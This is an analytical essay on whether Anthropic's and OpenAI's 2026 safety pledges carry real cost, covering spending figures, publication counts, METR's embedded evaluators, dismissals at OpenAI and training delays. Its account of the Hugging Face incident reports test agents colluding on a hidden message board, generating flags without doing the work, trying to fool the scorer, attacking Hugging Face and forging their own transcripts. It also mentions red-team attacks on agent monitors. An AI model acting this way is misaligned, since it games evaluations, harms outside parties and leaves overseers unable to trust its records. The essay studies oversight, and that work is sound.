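The spending categories Anthropic published are too broad to show how much went to safety verification and evaluation. In 2025 it spent $12.65 billion on operations, including $7.33 billion on computing, according to the L.A. Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). The computing figure covers both training models and running them for customers. In the first half of 2026, computing and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion (Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge*), and research and development cost $9.74 billion, according to a chart in R&D World.

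These two figures overlap. Anthropic had revenue of $16.29 billion and an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year, so its operating costs were just under $17 billion. Computing and research add up to $18.7 billion, so at least $1.7 billion must be counted in both. Some overlap is expected, since most AI research runs on rented chips. It could be several times larger than $1.7 billion, so a reader cannot work out how much Anthropic spent on research compute, or how much of that went to safety.

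Anthropic's published accounts don't show how much of its research budget went to safety work. A 2% share would have been about $195 million in those six months, and a 15% share almost $1.5 billion.

No one can use them to find a trend either. Anthropic's computing costs rose from $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025 to nearly $9 billion a year later, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing*. The company could have tripled its safety budget over that year and still have spent less on safety per dollar of computing than before.

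The accounts show that Anthropic was not short of money, with $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Much of that will go on data centres and chips, on which it plans to spend $518 billion in the coming years, but staff cost far less. Even at an assumed $2 million a year each, 150 transferred employees would cost $300 million a year, or about 1.5% of research spending at the rate of early 2026. The limits on such transfers are the number of skilled people and how badly the other teams want to keep them. Anthropic could also easily afford more outside testing.

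### The warnings in the prospectus

Many reports focused on how much of Anthropic's draft prospectus was about danger. Risk factors took up roughly 80 of the 261 pages in its main body, while the description of the business took up 48. SpaceX, which owns a rival AI developer, had devoted about 38 of 277 pages to risk factors. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Such warnings take little effort and help protect a company if investors later sue, so the number of pages is a poor measure of concern.

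Some of the admissions are more informative because they are bad for sales. Anthropic conceded that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them and put safeguards in place. It also warned that models may notice when they are being tested, which significantly limits how well it can judge their safety. If the company believes this, it has a reason to spend more on evaluation, but it did not tell investors that it would.

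It did tell them that customers' use of its products, and therefore its income, depends on new models, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is "inherent to remaining ...". Wang and Soni note that Anthropic released a new Opus model ten days after Amodei's September essay. Each researcher who moves from pretraining to alignment makes that pace harder to keep up, at least in the short run, so transfers from the teams that build new models are better evidence of a shift to safety than transfers from almost anywhere else in the company.

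Mowshowitz read the public version of Anthropic's prospectus and concluded that the company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On this reading, Anthropic would admit evaluators on its own but would slow down only together with the rest of the industry. Five weeks later, Amodei announced the transfers and the delay without waiting for other companies, which was somewhat more than a careful reader of the prospectus would have predicted. Anthropic had by then been a public company for two weeks, and its shareholders might have objected.

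OpenAI has not yet published comparable figures. It filed confidentially for a share offering in June, and the L.A. Times reports that Altman has signalled the offering won't go ahead amid mounting safety risks.

### Counting publications

Anyone can count published research. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected the titles of 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. Finke used a language model, Gemini Flash 3, to estimate from each title how likely the publication was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded each safety estimate to a yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to see how its share of safety publications had changed.

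Anthropic's share fell clearly, while OpenAI's rose and DeepMind's rose slightly. Finke had expected Anthropic to be well ahead but concluded that its reputation as the safety company came mostly from 2023, and that someone judging only by recent output might rank it level with OpenAI.

This surprising result comes from rather little data. OpenAI's 59 posts average about six a year, and if three of those six are about safety, the underlying share could plausibly be anything from about 15% to 85%. Fitting a curve across all the years reduces this uncertainty, but Finke notes that the companies' uncertainty ranges still overlap or nearly do.

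A worse problem with the Anthropic figure is that it leaves out many of the company's safety posts, which appear only on a separate site. A reader pointed this out in response to Finke's cross-post on a discussion forum, and Finke agreed that the study needed a second version. That site, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, lists at least three posts for May 2026 alone, while the pages Finke counted averaged about 17 a year on all subjects. If Anthropic's safety researchers have increasingly published there, a recount might show no decline, or even a rise.

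Another commenter objected that counting publications couldn't answer the question, because the companies hardly ever publish research that makes their best models more capable. Finke had assumed that they would publish successful results after about six months. The commenter replied that they mostly don't, but that they are still fairly good about publishing commercially useful safety work. DeepMind's share is also distorted because the company publishes a lot of science unrelated to its language models.

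A company with 20 safety projects and 80 capabilities projects might publish 15 of the safety projects and 5 of the others, so that safety makes up 75% of its publications. If it has a coding product to advertise the next year and publishes 15 capabilities projects instead of 5, safety's share drops to 50%, even though its researchers are doing the same work as before. Finke suggests that something like this may explain the trend at Anthropic.

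Companies also gain from publishing safety research. Amodei writes that other companies can adopt safety methods once they are published, and that many people have joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice. Both are good reasons to publish, and the public benefits, but a company that cared only about recruitment would also publish its safety work.

Finke's data end in 2025, before any of the appeals. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), a larger and more careful study by Strauss, Moure and colleagues, also uses data from before the appeals. It examines what kind of safety research gets published. Of the 9,439 papers on generative AI it considered from January 2020 to March 2025, 1,178 were on safety and reliability, or about one in eight. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities,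 so this proportion is not a figure for the companies alone.

The companies' papers increasingly dealt with models before release, covering alignment and testing and evaluation. Attention to problems that appear once people use the models, such as bias, declined. Strauss and colleagues found large gaps in research on areas including medicine, finance, misinformation and addictive features.

On this evidence, the companies' published safety research was shifting towards evaluation well before 2026, so a further rise this year would not necessarily be a response to the summer's events. The study also suggests that some of the growth in evaluation may have replaced other safety research, in which case safety research as a whole may not have grown.

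### Changes within safety research

A company can change what its safety researchers do without changing how many it has. In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team stopped aiming for a complete explanation of neural networks and turned to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey wrote that complete explanations had proved difficult, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were improving. Anthropic already uses such tools as the basis for some of its product monitors, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

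Such a change doesn't alter safety's share of staff and compute. But it fits what Amodei has been saying, since someone who expects dangerous models within a year or two has little use for research that takes ten years. It also brings the team closer to the product. If the danger remains after the 18 months, Anthropic may regret not having the slower research, which few commercial companies have a reason to fund.

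Staff numbers also leave out the safety research that AI agents do. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes how Claude worked on ten kinds of bad behaviour, one at a time. Claude searched the literature, proposed methods and training data, trained a model and tested the result. For each kind of behaviour, Anthropic used a handful of public benchmarks to measure how much of the gap to a perfect score Claude had closed.

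Work of this sort could produce impressive figures without making models much safer. Privacy was one of the ten, and Desai and colleagues found that privacy benchmarks, among others, track general capability. Someone still has to check whether models that score better also behave better.

### Which evidence is hardest to fake?

An audited figure for safety spending would be the hardest measure to fake, but Anthropic has not published one, and its current accounts are consistent with almost any level of safety effort. Publications would be the easiest to fake, because a company chooses what to publish and where, and can raise the share of its papers that are about safety without doing new research.

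Staff transfers would be hard to invent. If Amodei had made up the 100 transfers, members of three teams would have known at once, and some might have said so publicly, since more than 500 Anthropic employees signed a public statement about AI risk that summer. Outsiders can also look for the senior people on LinkedIn or in the author lists of papers. It would be much easier to exaggerate what the transferred employees are doing, for example by calling ordinary network security "safety", or to let them gradually return to their old work once public attention fades.

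For that reason, the dozens who moved first may be better evidence than the 100 who followed. Anthropic transferred them before it announced anything. It set no date for their return, and their old teams were still preparing for a training run in November. Dozens is a small number for a company of 5,300, and the evidence would be more convincing with a count of everyone already working on safety. But a company interested only in good press would probably have announced the transfers first.

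## Have outside evaluators received the access and money they were promised?

Most of what outsiders know about the companies' chips and staff comes from the companies themselves. Outside evaluators working in the companies' offices could check this information, and on September 12, 2026, Amodei and Altman both promised to let them in. By mid-October, Anthropic had admitted six researchers from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, while OpenAI was still finalising contracts. The promise was about access, and the large amount of money METR raised in 2026 came from philanthropists.

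### What an embedded evaluator is for

Amodei used the term "embedded evaluators" for these outsiders with employee-like access. He gave them the jobs of checking that the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, reporting incidents, and helping assess both how it trains its models and how the finished models behave. An ordinary outside tester gets a nearly finished model for a few weeks, while an embedded evaluator could also see the model's training run, unpublished test results, and staff arguments about whether to release it.

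Amodei compared the role to that of bank supervisors. A large bank understands its own risks better than outsiders do, so regulators station examiners inside it to spot dangerous bets early. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic concedes the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank examiner reports to an authority that can order the bank to change. The bank can't choose or remove its examiners. Their reports are mostly confidential, but this matters little because the regulator can still act on them.

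METR does not have the backing of a regulator. Its president, Chris Painter, has described it as accountable to "the public and the public's well-being" (Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*). If METR finds something alarming and Anthropic disagrees, METR can do little except publish. The right to publish therefore matters much more to an embedded evaluator than to a bank examiner, and the companies and evaluators spent the autumn arguing about that right.

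### How much access evaluators had before September

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let the outside evaluator METR examine their most capable internal models for a pilot study, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The access included the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before they answer. METR wrote that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions except what it noted in the report.

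METR's *Updates* lists more work of this kind. In March one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new weaknesses. In May METR (2026) reviewed the discussion of automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions.

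The companies were already giving METR access, and METR was already criticising them publicly. An evaluator based on site would be new, as would firm rules about what the company can cut.

### The Hugging Face review

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days to investigate the July break-in at Hugging Face. They described the results in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on August 26, 2026.

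OpenAI had been testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent proves that it has broken into a program by retrieving a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Each agent was supposed to work alone. But they all installed software from the same internal store, and some agents, mostly those whose exercises were impossible, discovered that they could leave messages for one another there. About 1,200 agents joined this message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. They soon worked out how to generate the flags without doing the exercises. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and disqualify them for this, so they looked for ways to fool it. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

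The review included findings unflattering to the company. Agents had researched how to forge or delete records of their own actions, and around 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated had forged passages, though all the forgeries it saw were small.

The investigators had planned to stay two days. In their first draft, they raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, and the company invited them back. They complained of gaps in a second draft, and OpenAI invited them back again and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. METR praised OpenAI for these steps, and they do suggest that the company wanted a sound report.

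OpenAI also limited what METR could review and publish. It set the dates the review could cover, and the scope left out earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to fix the problems. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, although METR could describe the terms of the work and state whether OpenAI had cut anything important. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one, so METR paraphrased others. METR also changed the structure, emphasis and tone in places after OpenAI commented on a draft.

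On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* thought OpenAI had demanded extremely restrictive terms and then taken full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash. The comparison is useful because an airline can't decide which days a crash inquiry covers, though the criticism seems harsh on a company that had no obligation to let anyone in.

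Three people could not read about 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR said were often unreliable. They would have benefited from more time on site, which an embedded evaluator would have.

### The terms at Anthropic

In September, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first partner for embedded evaluation. Anthropic had not yet settled what Faculty could see or how Faculty would report.

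As late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Indian Express). Yet Amodei had written in the September essay that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had spoken of their "editorial independence". Anthropic replied that the sources' account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods and conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve whole reports, only to redact confidential information. One of the sources thought Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by October 8.

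On October 15 Anthropic announced the results. The six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents or practices. It can demand redactions, but only in narrow categories that it defined in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic took out. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access:

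| Tier | What the evaluator sees | What it may publish | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Material for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | Its findings without approval, subject to redactions it can dispute | Nobody named |
| Third | Close to what an employee sees | Much the same as the second tier | METR |

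SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic may give SecureBio more freedom afterwards. Faculty's work is also at an early stage, and Anthropic was talking to Hugging Face about a similar role.

These terms are much better than OpenAI's terms for the August review, which let it cut anything non-public. They also go further than the companies' usual contracts. One that Reuters saw bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. This part of the promise does fairly well on the tests for a costly signal, because Anthropic has given up some control over what the public learns about it, and a company with something embarrassing to hide would have more to lose by doing so.

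METR still has less access than an Anthropic employee. Its researchers can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture (how the networks are designed). Customers and lawyers would expect the limits on customer data and privileged documents, but withholding the architecture is Anthropic's choice. The company says it generally tries to share architecture, after internal approval, when a question really requires it. Many employees presumably can't see all of these things either. According to Clubic, Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR's team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risks, which may help METR more than any single document would.

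Six evaluators is also a small number, about one for every 900 Anthropic employees. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said the comparison with banks works against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with what they receive. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, quoted in the same article, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week. They could both be right, and Krell sensibly proposed judging how serious Anthropic is by whether the number of evaluators grows as the models become more capable.

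### Trade secrets

The main reason the companies give for the limits is their fear that evaluators will carry valuable methods to competitors, since an organisation like METR works with several developers at once. One of Reuters' sources said the parties had discussed having employees watch the evaluators as they worked, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. At Anthropic, the six are cut off from the rest of METR, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

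This fear has some basis. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public AI models and had later probed its systems for weaknesses, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Leaking some of these secrets could be dangerous as well as expensive.

But the same facts often matter for judging risk, and the clearest case came on November 5. METR had examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research from August 12 to October 29. It had benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training and compute, and it interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

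Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful for its conclusions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgment more than is ideal. Mowshowitz points out that the redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks (thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Readers need that analysis most to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

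Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote that the company had "redacted a lot" and acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions by saying that explaining what was driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. His statement appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

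The second reason is a good one if you share Amodei's worries about the pace of AI, although it also suits the company. No government body was in a position to read the full version and act on it without publishing anything, as bank regulators do, so the choice was between making it public and sharing it with almost no one.

McCandlish also wrote that this project was separate from the embedded evaluators and began well before they did, so the redactions do not prove that Anthropic has broken the October terms. It is unclear whether those terms would have led to a different result. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* lists customer data, privileged material and architecture as the categories Anthropic can redact, and none obviously covers an account of why research has sped up. But Clubic reports that Anthropic also regards details of training and computing power as trade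 secrets. If Anthropic applies the categories broadly, the next report could omit the same information.

Even with the redactions, METR reached conclusions unfavorable to Anthropic. It compared the public version of the August risk report with the private one and with other internal data, and wrote that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that from her reading of the evidence, Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration in its responsible scaling policy. METR's comparison starts from a different period than the policy's does, so a doubling by METR's measure doesn't settle whether Anthropic crossed that threshold. McCandlish promised a report on where the company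 stood, which a bank examiner could have required by a set date.

In his reply to Amodei's November essay, Mowshowitz (thezvi) called the promise of embedded evaluators an excellent commitment that had "not entirely survived contact with reality". He thinks the companies have done good by admitting evaluators but haven't given them the full employee-like access they promised. He blames intellectual property, which makes such access expensive and annoying even for a well-meaning company. That fits the record at Anthropic, where the shortfall is mostly in what METR can share with others.

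METR also hasn't published an opinion on the resource claims most relevant to this question. The six could in principle check the records behind Anthropic's 6% figure for safety's share of research compute, or find out how many of the 100 transferred employees are still working on safety in the spring. Publishing a one-line confirmation would reveal very little to competitors.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

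Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company fired them for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but hadn't told him what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He understood this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denied (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)).

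Neither man thought this was the full explanation. Korbak believed OpenAI had really fired him for warning, over several months, that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, according to his post, which appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni believed they had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

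OpenAI denies this. In a statement on October 9, its research leaders said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on sensitive information. They said it also uncovered "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described in their open letter. The leaders wrote that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that OpenAI does not fire people for doing so. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the statement in full. The statement gives no details of the breach, and OpenAI said that a public back and forth would not be productive.

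By both sides' accounts, contact with an outside evaluator could have played some part in the firings, but the two sides disagree about whether it broke the rules and whether it was the real reason. Outsiders can't assess an unspecified breach, though a company is entitled to dismiss someone who leaks its secrets, and employers often can't discuss such cases freely. Mowshowitz (thezvi) wrote in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, which he attributed to OpenAI's track record.

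Whoever is right, the case could reduce evaluators' access even if no contract changes. METR's August review depended on OpenAI staff taking time to answer questions and find data. Employees who saw a security guard escort METR's main contact out of the building may stick strictly to the rules when answering the next question, or leave it to someone else. The three warned of this kind of chilling effect in their letter. Five days after OpenAI's statement, METR proposed that all developers let evaluators interview staff privately, which would address part of the problem.

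The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext for dropping METR. The early evidence is against that. On October 22 METR published the results of a three-week test in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. The work may have been under way before the dismissals, but OpenAI did not stop the publication.

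Anthropic and OpenAI promised on the same day to bring in embedded evaluators. Anthropic's evaluators started work about a month later. OpenAI said on October 9 that it was "actively finalizing contracts" and would announce details within weeks.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR announced in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months, about five times its $13.6 million in contributions for all of 2024.

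The comparison makes 2026 look somewhat better than it should, because a commitment can cover several years. In October 2024 METR announced about $17 million from the Audacious Project, which collects money from philanthropists for large projects (METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024)). That grant exceeds METR's total contributions for the year, so at least part of it must have counted towards later years. If the $71 million covers three years, it comes to about $24 million a year, which would still be a big increase.

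METR's notice describes what the money will pay for, including investigations of incidents and tests of monitoring systems, but doesn't name the donors. METR's *Why donate?* states that METR cannot accept gifts made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies, so the $71 million can't count as a shift of the developers' resources. It shows that wealthy people outside the companies want more verification. Redwood Research also received money from outside the developers, a $36 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving.

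Developers give METR access to their models and free use of them. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face review, but it estimates that it used about $400,000 in free credits, which probably cost OpenAI less than the list price to provide. METR's entire $71 million is about 0.7% of what Anthropic spent on research and development in the first half of 2026.

METR has good reasons not to take the developers' money. An evaluator that depends on fees from the companies it tests risks losing the next contract whenever it reports bad news, and a company that dislikes one evaluator can hire a more lenient one. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2024) warned that private evaluators such as Scale AI have financial incentives and conflicts of interest that can bias evaluations even when everyone acts in good faith. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include holding no shares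 in the company and not depending on it financially. It is unclear how that will work with Faculty, which belongs to a consulting company and normally sells its services.

Refusing fees removes only part of METR's conflict of interest, because it still depends on companies for access. To their credit, its investigators disclosed in a footnote to the Hugging Face review that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outside investigators again, and that this had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their substantive conclusions. Donors can't remove this pressure, because companies can still refuse access. METR also uses the access and credits that companies provide for its own research and engineering, so that work would suffer too if a company cut it off.

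Governments can also fund testing, as Britain does through its AI Security Institute. Or developers could pay into a common fund and let someone else choose who tests which company. The evaluator would then have no reason to please the company, as long as the company could not refuse it access. Guaranteeing that access would probably require a law.

Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of philanthropic money for AI safety, about $40 billion a year, depends on two AI companies' share offerings. Much of the funding for independent scrutiny could then come from people whose wealth depends on the companies under scrutiny. METR's rule covers current employees, but as worded it doesn't obviously cover a former employee who has sold their shares, or a foundation with a large holding of AI shares.

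For now, METR lacks researchers more than money. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, has said it struggles to hire enough of them despite the money it has raised. AI developers want to hire the same people. If developers are serious about verification, they could lend METR staff or avoid outbidding it for every good candidate, though lending staff would again raise the question of its independence.

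### Testing by rivals, and a common standards body

Companies could also test each other, since competitors have the necessary skills and computers and no reason to be lenient. OpenAI and Anthropic tried this in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models and published the results.

A rival does have other reasons to be interested in a company's models. That August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude because OpenAI's engineers had breached its terms by using Anthropic's coding tools shortly before GPT-5's release. OpenAI called its use of Claude normal industry practice and noted that Anthropic still had access to OpenAI's models. Anthropic said it would continue to let OpenAI use Claude for evaluation and safety work (Liberal.gr's *Η Anthropic διακόπτει την πρόσβαση της OpenAI στα μοντέλα Claude*). OpenAI had reportedly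 been comparing Claude with its own models on safety, programming and writing, and it isn't easy to let a rival test safety without also letting it test the other two. The exercise also covered models that anyone could already use. Embedded evaluators are meant to see unreleased models and training runs, which companies would be much warier of showing to a competitor.

In September 2026, Musk revived the idea, proposing that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies let rivals test their models before release.

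In July Hassabis had instead proposed a permanent US-led organisation to test frontier models. It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American stockbrokers and is supervised by a government agency. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that by mid-September leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test advanced models before release. The talks grew out of Hassabis's essay and started before that month's alarm, so they are better evidence of sincerity than if the companies had started them in response to it. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, also said that OpenAI had been working with the other two companies on safety for several weeks (Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*).

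A body like this could take the choice of evaluator away from the company and pay evaluators from membership fees. Whether it would do more depends on its powers. FINRA, for example, can fine a broker or bar it from the industry. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testing doesn't change what companies do unless someone also sets standards and requires them to fix the faults testers find.

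Weaker bodies have worked in other industries. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* gives the example of Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Carmakers take part voluntarily because they want good ratings. This works because car buyers can compare stars and care about surviving a crash. It is less clear that a company choosing a coding assistant would pay extra for one that is less likely to help take over the internet.

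At the end of September, President Trump and the heads of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for independent reviews. UA.News names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as signatories. The accord contains no clear instructions for carrying out the reviews, according to РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for evaluators to have full independence, broad access to models and protection from retaliation by the companies. Without rules on those points, a developer could probably satisfy the accord with a narrow review by an evaluator it chose and a report it approved before anyone else read it.

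## Have companies delayed models or given up revenue for the sake of safety?

Delaying work could be better evidence that a company means what it says about safety than giving evaluators access. A company gives up some secrecy when it lets evaluators in, but it loses sales when it holds back a finished model and loses time against its competitors when it postpones a training run. Anthropic and OpenAI both delayed work in 2026 and gave safety as the reason. How strong this evidence is depends on how much each company lost by the delay, whether it had a real choice, and how easily it can make up the loss.

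### Anthropic's six weeks

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay.

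Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. One critic on X, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), thought the company had simply missed its schedule and was presenting the delay as restraint.

Anthropic's prospectus is some evidence against that. On October 26, before the original start date, the company told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month", which is almost certainly the same delay. A team can foresee a technical delay a few weeks ahead, but describing a technical failure to investors as a choice would have been a legal risk.

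The prospectus also suggests a more ordinary motive for the pause. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* reports that Anthropic told investors it wanted to better protect its weights and intellectual property from theft, as any company with such valuable files would. In his essay, Amodei also gave alignment as a reason.

### What six weeks costs

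Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about two thirds of a two-month lead, or a third of a four-month lead. Amodei also wrote that US companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Six weeks is 12% to 23% of a lead that size. At least one rival, Google, kept going, releasing four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker.

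The next Claude model will probably fall less than six weeks behind, though, because Anthropic's researchers can use the wait to run small experiments. Many improvements come from such experiments, and any that the researchers find before January can go into the big run. Anthropic is also adding chips. If its computing power grows fourfold a year, which Epoch AI's estimates make plausible, it will have about 17% more after six weeks. A run that would have taken 12 weeks on the November chips could then take a little over ten, and finish about four weeks late. If the new research cut another two weeks from the run, the net delay would be only two weeks.

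These numbers are illustrative, and new data centres add capacity in large steps, so the saving could be much smaller, but not all of the six weeks would be lost.

Drawing on the prospectus, Mowshowitz on thezvi puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and concludes that the company will need more. A company that short of chips can use those set aside for a training run to serve paying customers while the run waits. That would make the delay less expensive, but it doesn't mean a shortage caused it.

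Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, ABC News reports, so investors didn't seem to mind it. The essay may have had little to do with the rise, though, because the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy.

The delay was small, but it still matters somewhat because Anthropic didn't wait for other companies. Nine months earlier, in February, it had dropped its promise to pause, arguing, as Williams and Freund explain, that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

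### The 14-day wait

Amodei also announced that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier. During the wait, staff can use the model for alignment, security and other safety work, but not for research meant to make future models more capable. The wait is meant to give people time to study a new model before using it to help build the next one. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

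The two versions differ far more than their lengths suggest. Suppose a company trains a new frontier model every three months, and each model lets its researchers work 20% faster than the last. Work that takes 14 days with the old model would take 11.7 days with the new one, so waiting 14 days to use the new model would set the company's research back 2.3 days.

| Length of the wait | Share of each three months without the new model | Research time lost per model |
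|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 15% | 2.3 days |
| 60 days | 66% | 10 days |
| 90 days | 99% | 15 days |

On these assumptions, Anthropic's voluntary wait sets its research back by about three days per model. Under a 90-day rule, a model would start helping with capabilities research just as its successor was ready. The setback is larger for models that speed up research more. If a new model doubled the pace of research, even a 14-day wait would set research back by a week. This is sensible, since the rule is meant to restrain that kind of model.

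Anthropic may be giving up even less, since a careful company would spend some of the 14 days testing a new model anyway before letting its staff rely on it. Anthropic also decides which work counts as safety work. Tech Trenches objects that Amodei doesn't mention anyone checking the 14 days or publishing a log of the jobs that used the new model. METR's researchers at Anthropic could presumably do this check without learning many trade secrets, because they would need only a list of jobs and their purposes.

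The experiment is weak evidence of commitment because Anthropic can end it whenever it likes, but it could be quite useful as a trial. If researchers keep finding ways to label capabilities work as safety work, Congress should know that before it writes a longer wait into law.

### Mythos and the lost months

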